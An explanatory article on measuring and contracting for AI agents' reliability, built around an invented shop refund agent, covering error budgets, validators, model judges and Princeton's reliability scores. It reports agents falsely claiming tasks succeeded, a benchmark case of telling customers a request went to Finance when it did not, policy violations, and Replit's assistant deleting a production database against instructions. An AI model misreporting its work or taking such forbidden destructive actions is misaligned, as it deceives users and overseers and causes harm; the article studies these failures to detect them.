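# Reliability service levels for AI agents: checking outputs, escalating ambiguous tasks and setting failure thresholds

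## What is a service level, and what changes when the service is an AI agent?

A service level is a numerical target for how well a service must work and how often it may fail. Companies that run websites and cloud storage have long used these targets to manage their own work and make promises to customers. Many of them now also run AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over several steps using tools such as search, code or a company's databases. People who depend on an agent want to know how often it gets the task right. This is much harder to measure than the minutes a website was down, because an agent's work can look finished and still be wrong.

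### The vocabulary of service levels

The usual terms come from site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping large online services running. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016, edited by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues), defines them.

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that a service answers. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for an indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests over four weeks. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract in which the provider promises a service level and accepts a consequence for missing it, often a rebate. People often confuse SLOs with SLAs. Under Google's test, a target is an SLO if missing it has no explicit consequence.

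Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) by Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, recommends writing an indicator as a fraction, good events divided by all events. The error budget is the number of failures that the objective allows in the period. A 99.9% objective allows 0.1% of requests to fail, so a service with 3 million requests has a budget of 3,000 errors, and one outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

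Google's engineers argue for allowing some failures because components will sometimes fail whatever one does, each further step towards 100% reliability costs more and gives users less, and a service that may never fail can never change, since changes cause most outages. The team may release new features while some of the error budget remains. Once it runs out, a written policy takes effect, such as a freeze on changes until the service is back within its objective. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues about agents that help run Google's own systems, still calls objectives and error budgets the industry standard.

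### A refund agent

Suppose that an online shop runs an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a month. A customer writes in. The agent looks up the order, compares the case with the shop's refund policy, instructs the payment system to pay (or declines), and writes a reply. The shop sets one objective: the agent must handle 98% of each month's requests correctly. The error budget is

(100% − 98%) × 10,000 = 200 failures a month.

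If a careless edit to the policy text leads to 60 wrong refunds in one afternoon, those errors use up 30% of the month's error budget. Whether 98% is a sensible target depends on what a wrong refund costs.

The model works within a harness, the software that supplies context, runs the model's tool calls and passes on its questions. In the shop, the harness gives the model the customer's message and the current policy, and sends the payment instruction that the model writes. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. If the connection drops while the agent is settling a request and the harness starts again, that request has had two runs. The shop should count the request once and make sure it doesn't pay the customer twice. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists duplicate effects from retried work among the recurring failures in long-running software tasks.

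A failure may start in any of these parts. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles refunds, compensation and handoffs to staff for Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta. When they confirm a failure, they check whether the model, the policy text, a tool or the harness caused it, because retraining the model to work around a broken tool would make matters worse. The customer with the wrong refund does not care which part failed, so the objective has to cover the whole service, model and harness together, even though different teams make the repairs.

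### Why an agent's failures are hard to count

A web server attaches a status code to every response, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed. In a worked example about a mobile game, Google counts every response with one of these codes as a failure and every other response as a success. Over four weeks, the game's servers received 3,663,253 requests and answered 3,557,865 successfully, or 97.123%. Google can calculate this figure from the status codes without anyone reading the responses.

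The method assumes that a response without an error code usually has the right content. This is mostly safe for a program that looks up a stored score and returns it, because engineers can test the program before release and it will then do the same thing each time. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* accounts for exceptions by separating explicit errors, such as a code of 500, from implicit ones, where the server returns 200, the code for success, with the wrong content. Only an end-to-end test of the system can detect implicit errors.

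Implicit errors are no longer exceptional when the service is an agent. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle, and the agent refunds the toaster from the same order. The order database responds normally, the payment system accepts the instruction, and the customer gets a polite reply within seconds, so every automatic counter records a success. *Loop Engineering* gives a parallel case from software deployment, where a 200 code proves that a server accepted the request to install a new version, but not that the new version is running. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) makes the same point about agents that manage computer networks, which may act on stale information or apply half of a change while the service still looks healthy.

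An agent still needs availability and speed targets. If the refund agent is unreachable for one day, about 330 customers get no answer, which is more than the whole monthly budget for wrong results. A correct refund that arrives after the promised date is also a failure, which Google would class as an error by policy. But these targets don't measure whether an answer is correct. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a formal language for writing service level agreements for agents, on the grounds that none existed and that the field had no agreed model of agent quality. Its list of qualities includes correctness, but its example agreement sets a limit on delay, which the toaster refund would meet: the first piece of text must appear within one second on average over the last ten messages.

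Google's older texts advise every team to track correctness, but add that it usually depends more on the data in a system than on the infrastructure, and so is usually not the reliability engineers' job. That division of labour does not suit the refund agent, because the service it provides is picking the right order and the right amount.

The *Workbook* distinguishes between an indicator's specification (what matters to users) and its implementation (how to measure it). "The share of refund requests handled correctly" is a good specification, but it is hard to implement. Google suggests two ways to measure correctness, both of which the shop could copy. It could feed the system inputs with known right answers, or sample real cases and work out the right answers by a separate, more expensive method. Both require work beyond collecting server logs.

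### Validators and silent failures

A validator is any check that accepts or rejects an output. It can be a rule, a test, another model or a person. For example, the shop might reject any refund larger than the price of the order. This rule would stop a 500-euro refund on a 50-euro order, and would let the toaster refund through. A silent failure is a wrong result that no check or person has flagged.

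*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of agents that operate desktop computers by mouse and keyboard on 233 tasks, such as shopping online or editing spreadsheets. The system failed 125 of them. In 111 of those failures (89%), it reported success although the files or settings were wrong, and in the other 14 it stopped openly. The evaluator detected the false reports by inspecting the actual state of the computer and ignoring what the agents reported. We can't use this result from one system on desktop tasks to estimate how often an agent would falsely report success on refunds, but it is a strong reason not to use an agent's own report as the indicator. Asking the agent to check again may not help either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reproduces a real session in which a developer asked a coding agent to re-verify a feature item by item.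 The agent declared all ten items complete, but the feature failed on a missing database column when the developer next tried to use it.

Some results are wrong even though the final record is right. Completion means the agent finished the work, compliance means it followed the rules, and success requires both. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that had been scored as successes on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, including refunds. Between 27% and 78% of these runs contained a violation, such as a broken policy or a false statement to the customer. The exact shares deserve some caution because the models tested (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) are no longer the newest and GPT-5 also judged the runs. When the researchers read 131 cases themselves, however, they found recurring kinds of violation in each model,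 as well as several faults in the benchmark.

A live service has no evaluator with the right answers, and Jiang and colleagues say that no verifier can certify a whole customer conversation. They have an external AI model screen conversations and analyse the suspicious ones, and they count a failure only after an independent review confirms it. Conversations that never get the full analysis stay in the total without counting as failures, so the confirmed failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate. In a fixed offline test, five rounds of retraining reduced the confirmed rate from 6.42% to 1.97%. A shop with a 98% objective could not conclude from the 1.97% figure that it was within its 2% failure budget, because the true rate also includes any failures the inspection missed.

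### Requests that do not settle what to do

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the request. An underspecified task is one whose instructions are ambiguous or leave out something the agent needs.

An ambiguous instruction has more than one reasonable reading. For example, a customer writes "please refund my last order". She ordered headphones on Monday, which have not arrived, and a kettle the week before, which came on Tuesday. "Last" could mean the last thing she ordered or the last thing she received. This is dangerous because the agent can issue either refund, so no step fails if it picks the wrong one.

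When information is missing, the task has only one reading, but a fact needed to complete it is absent. For example, a customer reports a broken lamp and the policy requires a photograph, but there is no photograph. An agent can fail by inventing the missing fact or by proceeding without it, but it can also fail in less obvious ways. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) includes a request to backdate a subscription refund for which no proof of cancellation was available. The agent made the necessary searches, found no cancellation record, and attempted no payment. It then reported the refund as blocked when it should have deferred the decision, so a customer would think the refund had been refused when it was still undecided.

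The remedies also differ. Missing information may be in a database that the agent can search, the customer may have it, or it may not exist. But only the customer knows which order she meant, so the agent should send her a clarification request (a question to the person who set the task) asking whether she means the headphones or the kettle. The harness delivers the question and resumes the work when she replies.

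An escalation passes a task or decision from the agent to a responsible person. The agent refers claims above its spending limit to the finance team. It also refers gaps in the policy to that team, because customers can't settle them. For instance, a rule might allow refunds "within 30 days" without specifying whether the days run from order or delivery.

An escalation has to actually transfer the request, and agents do not always do this. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has a task in which a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer. One wrong reply is to say that the agent has passed the request to Finance. In another task, the operator's instructions tell the agent to say this to customers, although nobody has sent Finance anything. A shop that counted escalations by the wording of replies would include both, so it should count the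 cases that reach the finance team's queue.

### The possible results of a request

After any questions and answers, each refund request ends in one of five ways. The figures are invented and describe one month.

| Result | Example | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent refunds the right order, or rightly declines, and its reply is true | 8,900 |
| Wrong and caught | The agent submits a refund above the price of the order, and a rule rejects it | 120 |
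| Wrong and unnoticed | The agent refunds the toaster, and nobody complains | 180 |
| Escalated with reason | A claim above the agent's limit goes to the finance team | 600 |
| Escalated needlessly | A routine claim with all its documents goes to the finance team | 200 |

The agent got 300 requests wrong, which is 3% of the total and 100 more than the budget of 200. But the shop knows about only 120 of them. Its dashboard shows 98.8% correct with 80 failures left in the budget, so the shop doesn't start a freeze or review. Better validators would make the reported figure worse at first, because they would move cases from the third row to the second.

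This calculation depends on two conventions that the shop should write down. First, the shop judges each result when the agent submits it, so an error counts against the error budget even if a rule stops it before payment. A shop that cared only about what reaches customers could leave those errors out. Second, the shop never counts an escalation as a failure. An agent that escalated all 10,000 requests would therefore score 100% and do no useful work, so the shop needs a second indicator for needless escalations. Status codes can't supply that indicator either, because someone has to judge whether the agent could have settled the case itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes finer measures, such as how consistent an agent is across repeated interactions and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

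## What should be measured in an agent's work?

The most obvious thing to measure is the share of requests that an agent handles correctly, which is the basis of the shop's 98% objective. Before letting an agent pay out money, the shop would also want to know whether it decides the same request the same way each time, whether it copes with careless typing, how reliably its confidence indicates that it is right, and how much damage its errors do.

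*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, turns these concerns into twelve scores under four headings taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability means that its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that its failures do limited harm. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

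Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think we can't yet apply this definition to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will face or which conditions a reliability guarantee covers. They also leave out uptime and ease of repair, which depend mostly on the servers.

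### Consistency

Two agents could each handle 90% of a shop's refund requests correctly and make about 1,000 errors a month. If requests come in ten equally common kinds, the first agent might get nine kinds right every time and always get the tenth wrong, such as orders paid for partly with a gift card. The second might get each kind right 90% of the time. The shop can deal with the first agent's errors by sending gift-card orders to its staff, but it has no such remedy for the second agent's errors because they follow no pattern.

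Two measures separate these agents. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed, a measure that systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, a wiki article, traces to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

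| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second agent | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The right measure depends on whether someone can pick out a successful run. A programmer with reliable tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 suits her case. The shop can't choose among refunds after paying them. If five customers send in the same claim, it needs all five decisions to be correct, which is what pass^5 measures.

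Rabanser and colleagues use a related score, outcome consistency. They run each task several times and note the share of successes, p. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. The score is 1 minus the variance as a fraction of that maximum:

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

When an agent runs each task five times, a task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task also scores 1 if every run fails, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score.

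Published figures may use different versions of the formula, so it is worth checking which one before comparing them. The preprint used an estimate of the variance that is too high for this purpose. With five runs, every mixed result came out at −0.25, which the software then raised to 0, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, gives the corrected formula and credits four readers with pointing out the problem, but a March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology* page still has the old formula.

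Two successful runs can also differ in which actions the agent takes or in what order. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy, pays and replies in one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order in another. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for the mix is 1. To score the sequence, the researchers count the single changes needed to turn one sequence into the other (two here) and divide by the length of the longer sequence (four), which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. An auditor who has to reconstruct why the agent paid might care about this difference, but most customers wouldn't, and variety is partly what people want from a brainstorming tool, so the researchers let users drop the measure.

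The last consistency score covers time, money and other resources. If an agent's runs cost 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the ratio of the standard deviation to the average is 0.5, and the score for cost alone is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

### Robustness

Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that handles 90% of test requests correctly as written and 81% after rewording scores 81/90 = 0.90.

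Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation but the same meaning. They renamed fields and changed date and time formats, so that a database returned "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". They also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls.

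The fault test is milder than it sounds. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. With 20% of calls failing at first, only about 2% still fail after the retries (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would perform on a day when the shop's payment system is down.

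### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it had got the task right. Many of the more refined methods need either labelled examples for training or access to a model's internal values, which the suppliers of the leading models don't provide.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, one sorts the tasks into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes there:

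calibration error = sum over bins of (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |share of successes − average confidence|

The published score is 1 minus this error.

Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. One pairs every success with every failure and counts the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

discrimination = (pairs with the success higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

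A score of 0.5 is what random confidence would produce, and 1 means that every success had a higher confidence than every failure.

The Brier score combines the two. It is usually the average squared gap between confidence and result, where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

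They illustrate the difference with two imaginary agents that each handle ten refund requests and get seven right. Agent A states 70% confidence every time, while Agent B states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | \|0.7 − 0.7\| = 0 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125 |
| Discrimination | 21 ties out of 21 pairs = 0.5 | 21 out of 21 pairs = 1 |
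| Brier score | 1 − (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.79 | 1 − (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.09)/10 = 0.97 |

Although Agent A is perfectly calibrated, the shop can use its confidence only to predict the monthly total. Agent B is less well calibrated, but its three errors are easy to find. Discrimination is the property that matters for deciding which requests a person should see.

### Why severe violations need their own number

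In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A success rate couldn't have exposed this risk, because it would count the deletion as one failure, the same as a misspelt reply. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a test of severity could have exposed it beforehand, though they say this in hindsight and didn't run the test on Replit's agent.

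Their compliance score is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule. For the remaining tasks, a model judge grades each violation, and the researchers give the worst one a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high):

severity score = 1 − average weight over the tasks with a violation

Suppose the shop reviews 100 requests and finds violations in four. In three the agent skipped a minor step, and in one it paid a refund into a stranger's account. The average weight is (3 × 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.44, so the severity score is 0.56. The overall safety score multiplies how often violations happen by how bad they are:

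safety = 1 − 0.04 × 0.44 = 0.98

That looks excellent, and yet at this rate the shop would pay 100 strangers a month.

Averaging the safety score with the others obscures the risk further. An agent that scores 0.80 for consistency, robustness and predictability and 0.99 for safety would average 0.85, so including safety would raise its overall score even though one run in every hundred ended in catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use the plain average of the other three scores as their overall reliability score, and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

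The argument also counts against their own safety score, which is an average too. An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), and so does an agent with one high-severity violation (1 − 0.01 × 1). In an older table, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent kept the rules on 97% of tasks and scored 0.98 for safety, but its severity score was only 0.25, which means its violations averaged somewhere between medium and high.

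The weights are also debatable. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data is a high-severity error, scored at 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the conversion to weights treats any score from 5.5 to 8 as medium. A shop would do better to define its own severe errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, count them separately, and limit how many are acceptable.

### What the Princeton study found

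The final version of the study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer. In τ-bench, a language model plays an airline customer, the agent follows a policy and uses the airline's tools, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Each model ran every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word. This removes deliberate randomness, so the remaining variation came from other sources, such as rounding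 differences in the hardware.

The table gives Princeton's figures for three of the newest models, averaged over both benchmarks.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 79.1% | 71.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
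| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Compliance | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 have almost the same overall score but different strengths. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most accurate of all 15 agents, but its confidence is close to useless for finding its errors. Its Brier score would have been better, about 0.84 instead of 0.81, if it had stated 80% confidence on every task. GPT-5.5 fails more often, but its confidence is a much better guide to which tasks it has failed. A business might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5 if it has staff to check doubtful cases, but probably not otherwise.

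The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. I would not read much into the difference between those ranges, because the scales differ.

The least accurate agent already scores 0.69, because failing the same tasks every time counts as consistency, so other agents can score at most 0.31 higher. Comparisons between successive models are firmer evidence. The newest models are all noticeably more accurate, but Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

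Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 and has little to do with accuracy. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.84 with 79.2% accuracy, and another agent gets the same score with 12.9% accuracy. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they can attempt a task in more ways. All the agents are more consistent in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Part of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated, because a change in order lowers only the order score, while a change in the mix generally lowers both.

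In the robustness tests, most agents coped with faults almost perfectly, as expected given how few faults reached them. Rewording the questions did more harm. The agent with the highest reliability score on GAIA answered 68.5% of the questions correctly, but only about 53% when the same questions were written in a casual style (a rewording score of 0.77). This is worrying for a shop, because its customers all write differently. On τ-bench, however, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, perhaps because an airline's tools allow only a few courses of action. A refund agent's work is more like the airline tasks than the GAIA questions.

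Calibration has improved a great deal, from 0.36 for the weakest agent to 0.93 for the best. Discrimination has improved less, and no agent exceeds 0.75. In recent models, it has generally risen on τ-bench but stagnated or fallen on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence improved most agents' accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

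The newest models also break fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the error the shop fears most. But GPT-4o judged the violations, and it is an old model that makes errors too. The test also had only 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each), too few to reveal much about a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs.

Each score describes a model in a particular harness on a particular kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 puts its consistency at 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark. When they audited the GAIA harness, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that every task with a certain type of spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing. They fixed both faults for the final version. A company that runs similar tests on its own agent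 should expect some faults like these and look for them before blaming the model.

### Would a good enough agent make these measures redundant?

Two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two 90% agents do. An agent that never fails would not have this problem, because it is consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably stay so because researchers keep making the benchmarks harder.

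The objection is stronger for some of the scores than this reply suggests. Outcome consistency can't fall below (2 × accuracy − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same chance of success. At 80% accuracy the floor is 0.36, so agents can still differ widely. At the shop's 98% it is 0.92, and measuring consistency would add little. The Brier score has a similar limitation. An agent that is right 98% of the time and always states 98% confidence scores 0.98, even though its confidence is the same for errors and successes.

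Discrimination and severity are the two measures that a shop with a good agent should keep. At 98% accuracy, the shop still has 200 failures a month. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the agent marked all of them as doubtful or none, or whether they cost five euros each or five hundred.

How much these measurements matter also depends on who acts on the output. If an employee approves each refund before payment, an inconsistent agent is mainly a nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, and that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

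### Writing the measures into an agreement

A shop that buys its agent from a supplier will want some of these numbers in the contract. In AgentSLA, the language Jouneaux and Cabot designed for this purpose, an agreement consists of guarantee terms. Each term names the agent it covers, any conditions that must hold before the promise applies, and one or more objectives. An objective compares a metric with a threshold, and the writer can join several comparisons with "and" or "or". An invented term for the refund agent might contain the following:

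| Part of the term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The refund agent |
| Condition | The order database is available |
| Objective | Accuracy of at least 98%, averaged over a month |
| Uncertainty of the metric | 0.5 percentage points |
| Provider of the metric | An outside review firm |

The language needs an entry for uncertainty because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and so do measurements of it. If the review firm reports 98.2%, the true figure could be anywhere from 97.7% to 98.7%, and the shop can't tell whether the supplier kept its promise. The contract would have to state who gets the benefit of the doubt. The language also has entries for how confident a metric's provider is in its measurements and how many people recommend that provider.

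Another type of metric tracks drift, a change in the agent's behaviour over time. It is the average over the latest period minus the average over the period before. If accuracy was 98.4% last month and is 97.6% this month, the drift is −0.8 points, and an objective could require it to stay above −0.5. An agent that slowly declined by 0.3 points every month would meet this objective every time but be 3 points worse after ten months, so the shop needs the fixed threshold as well.

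Jouneaux and Cabot use little of this in their own example, which promises only a fast first response, has no conditions and sets the uncertainty to zero. Some of the qualities on their list, such as creativity and diversity of output, have no precise metric that they know of. Users can't yet add their own metrics, so a shop that wanted to limit payments to the wrong person would have to use what is already on the list. The list does include accuracy, defined as the percentage of correct predictions. The accompanying software checks that an agreement is well formed, for instance that the units exist and that a provider's confidence lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't check that anyone can measure what is promised, such as 98% accuracy.

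## How can an output be checked without an answer key?

Researchers test an agent by comparing its results with answers worked out beforehand. The shop has no such answers for the 10,000 requests it receives each month, but it does know the form of a valid payment instruction, the limits in its refund policy and the entries in its payment records. Every validator checks an output against some of this knowledge and misses the errors that knowledge doesn't cover.

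The table lists the kinds of validator roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Later outcomes cost little to record, but they come last because a customer has usually suffered the error by the time the shop learns of it.

| Validator | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | The amount is a number and the order number exists | Malformed instructions | Any well-formed error |
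| Business rule | No refund may exceed the price of the order | Errors that someone foresaw | The toaster refund |
| Comparison of records before and after | The payment system shows the refund that the reply mentions | Refunds that the agent announced but never paid | Payments that the agent made and reported but shouldn't have made |
| Executable test | The agent settles made-up orders with known right results | Repeatable errors, before release | Situations that nobody put in the test |
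| Model judge | A language model reads the conversation | Odd replies and some breaches of policy | Errors that the agent describes with confidence |
| Sampled expert review | A finance employee reworks 200 random requests | Most errors in the sample, foreseen or not | Errors outside the sample, including most rare ones |
| Later outcomes | A complaint or a reversed payment | Errors that customers notice and mind | Overpayments, which few customers report |

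### Rules, records and tests

Format checks and business rules cost almost nothing to run, so the shop can apply them to every request and stop a bad payment before it goes out. But someone has to think of each rule, and a program can't easily apply a clause such as "damaged through no fault of the customer".

Comparing the records before and after a run can catch an agent that claims work it hasn't done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with agents built on eight families of models. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations, the agent claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. The shop can catch this without an answer key by having a program look for the payment whenever a reply mentions one. In a set of telecom tasks where the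 simulated customer could check the result, false claims made up only 3% of failures. However, Advani had just one such set and doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference.

A more ambitious check is whether the records should have changed at all. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks and recorded every change the agents made to the database. A short program then compared whether the task called for a change with whether one happened. An agent fails this write check if it cancels a booking against the policy or never makes a change the customer was entitled to.

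Two annotators also labelled 120 of the conversations and, in 53, faulted the agent's decision to change the data or leave it alone. The program caught 24 of these and missed 29. In 25 of those it missed, the agent made a change when one was due, but got the content or timing wrong. The toaster refund is an error of this type.

The write check also needs part of an answer key, because someone has to say whether each request calls for a change. Im suggests that companies specify this for each type of request. That would work for "where is my parcel?", where no money should move, but not for "please refund my lamp", where the agent has to decide whether to give a refund.

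Executable tests do come with full answers, but for made-up customers and orders. The shop can run the agent on these test cases after every change to the model, the policy text or the tools. Such a test could have exposed the careless policy edit that caused 60 wrong refunds in one afternoon. Passing the tests gives little assurance about requests unlike those in the test set.

### Model judges

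A model judge can read every conversation at low cost. Im paid $5.10 to have GPT-4.1 mini judge all 2,160 conversations twice each, with the policy included in its input. At that price, judging the shop's 10,000 monthly requests twice each would cost about $24 a month.

Without the policy, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. Nearly all the disagreements were false passes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the answer key marked as failures.

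Im then compared several judges with the annotators' labels on the 120 conversations. In 11 of these conversations, the agent had made a change the policy forbade.

| Validator | Agreement with annotators on whether the agent did the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations rejected (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, without the policy | 60% | 10 | 1 |
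| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's answer key | 82% | 0 | 9 |

Passing every conversation would have matched the annotators' verdicts 57% of the time, so GPT-4.1 mini added almost nothing. The write check had a perfect record on the 11 forbidden changes partly because Im counted only unexpected changes, which are exactly what the check looks for. The sample is also small, and the annotators were Im and a colleague. Newer judges than GPT-5.6 Sol may well do better. Still, adding one policy document turned a fairly balanced judge into one that rejected most good work, so adjusting a judge's instructions is risky.

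Advani's study suggests why judges pass so many failures. Five models judged conversations under five sets of instructions, and the best combination of model and instructions reached a discrimination of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Three of the judges rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as much more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges were fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same bias could plausibly affect any validator that reads an agent's account of its own work.

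Advani got better results from a much simpler program, a classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled conversations. Its discrimination was 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method could send 10% of conversations to a person, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's alarms were false. The shop should expect a higher share of false alarms, because false claims were several times as common in Advani's data as silent failures are in the shop's invented month. The classifier also depends on local vocabulary. Its discrimination fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, and a simple version needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to recover.

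### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge that makes errors can still help to measure an agent, provided that the shop knows how often it errs. Suppose that a share p of outputs is correct, and that the judge passes correct outputs with probability s and rejects wrong ones with probability t. The judge's pass rate q then includes correct outputs that it rightly passes and wrong ones that it lets through:

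q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening tests. For example, suppose the agent gets 9,500 of 10,000 requests right in a month, with s = 0.95 and t = 0.80.

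| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 correct outputs | 9,025 | 475 |
| 500 wrong outputs | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 9,125 | 875 |

The raw pass rate is 91.25%, and the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (0.9125 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.7125 / 0.75 = 0.95

This judge understates a good agent's accuracy, because the agent produces so many correct outputs for the judge to reject by mistake, and it would overstate a poor agent's. The two kinds of error cancel out at an accuracy of 80%, where (1 − p)(1 − t) equals p(1 − s). The correction fixes only the monthly rate. It doesn't show which 100 of the 9,125 passed outputs are wrong, and a shop that blocked every rejected output would hold up 475 correct ones.

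To estimate s and t, experts label a random sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include outputs that the judge passed, because those contain the errors it missed. Suppose the experts label 400 outputs and find 380 correct and 20 wrong. If the judge passed 361 of the 380, s is 361/380 = 0.95. If it rejected 16 of the 20, t is 16/20 = 0.80. These estimates assume that the experts are always right, although experts sometimes disagree.

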